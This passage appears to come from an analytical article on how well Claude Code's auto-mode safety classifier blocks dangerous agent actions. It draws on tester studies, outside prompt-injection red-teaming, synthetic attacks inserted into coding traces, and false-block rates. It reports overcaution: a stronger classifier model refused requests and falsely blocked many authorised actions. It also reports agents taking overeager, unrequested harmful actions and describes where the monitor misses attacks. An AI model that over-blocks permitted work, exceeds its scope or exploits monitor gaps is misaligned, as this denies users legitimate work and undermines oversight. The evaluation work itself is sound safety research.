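Using a stronger model as the classifier did not remove the need for clear rules. With Claude Opus 5.5, only one of the 24 actions got through, but the model had refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

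### The evidence from August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, it published new results, including a comparison of auto mode with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked it 937 times (89%).

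The overlap between the two is informative:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

If testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

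Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the testers saw. A classifier tends to give the same command the same verdict each time, so repeats add little evidence about how it would handle new commands. Suppose there were nine commands, each shown to 117 testers, and auto mode always blocked eight of them and never blocked the ninth. It would have blocked 936 of 1,053, almost exactly the published count. There may well have been many more than nine commands, but with nine, the 95% confidence interval for the block rate on new commands would be 52% to nearly 100%, compared with 87% to 91% if all 1,053 were different.

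The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, so they test whether auto mode detects obvious harm, not whether it can work out whose files a vague request covers. The testers were working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own production systems might read prompts more carefully, although Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of them.

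**Injection attacks.** Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack Claude Code with planted instructions. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and kept the scenarios hidden from Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%. But an attack that fails once will usually fail again, so the attempts are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the results are compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 4% of similar scenarios.

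The larger problem is that auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop. With all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. The result is good news about Claude Code as a whole, but it can't show how much auto mode contributed.

The same test was more informative about Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewer on. The reviewer therefore appears to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. Willison notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that a security researcher later reported successful attacks outside the tested scenarios.

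To find weaknesses in auto mode's classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding traces and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the separate set are good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to known examples, though the same team wrote both sets.

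**Real sessions.** Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is the only comparison based on real harm, but people may have used the two modes for different work. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do this, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions even if auto mode prevents none.

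Gusto also found that about 10% of its session transcripts contained a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier reviews 26 safe actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

### What a company with other tools and users can rely on

The best-supported claim is that auto mode will probably make a company safer if its developers approve nearly everything or have switched permission checks off. For that to be true, the classifier only has to catch obvious dangers often, and it did so in both the tester study and the synthetic data leaks. The claim doesn't extend to a company whose staff review each action carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

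The miss rates of 5.7% and 11% support a weaker claim, that auto mode will catch most blatant attempts to destroy or leak data in another company's coding projects. But both rates come from commands that Anthropic or its contractors supplied, and each was measured on the version of the classifier in use at the time.

The data don't support assuming that the 17% miss rate for overeager actions holds in other settings. On ambiguous operations work, the classifier missed 42% to 70% of the unsafe actions it judged, and it never received some other unsafe actions. A company can probably lower the miss rate by stating in each request what the agent may touch.

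The 0.4% false positive rate doesn't carry over either. Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Code on AgentDojo tasks with banking and Slack tools, which is the closest published test of how the classifier would perform at a company with different tools. The classifier blocked about 12% of the authorised actions. If errors are independent, a harmless run with ten reviewed actions would have a 72% chance of at least one block at that rate, compared with 4% at Anthropic's rate. The miss rate couldn't be measured on these tasks because the agent proposed no out-of-scope actions. Anthropic's August post doesn't include an updated false positive rate, although the classifier had become stricter in several ways by then.

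No published result covers a different kind of user. Claude Code's user is normally a developer with authority over the project, so the user's messages can reasonably count as permission. A customer service agent's user may be a stranger with no authority to approve the refund they are asking for. Anthropic faced a similar problem with agents that delegate work to other agents. The second agent's "user" is the first agent, so every delegated task looks authorised. Anthropic added a check at the point of delegation. A company building a similar monitor for a customer-facing agent would need its own way to establish who can approve which actions.

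A company can check the false positive rate before relying on auto mode by running its agent on ordinary harmless tasks until the classifier has evaluated about 300 actions. A rate of 0.4% would produce about one block and a rate of 12% about 36, so even this small test would show which figure is closer. Logs from the test would also show which actions skipped the classifier.
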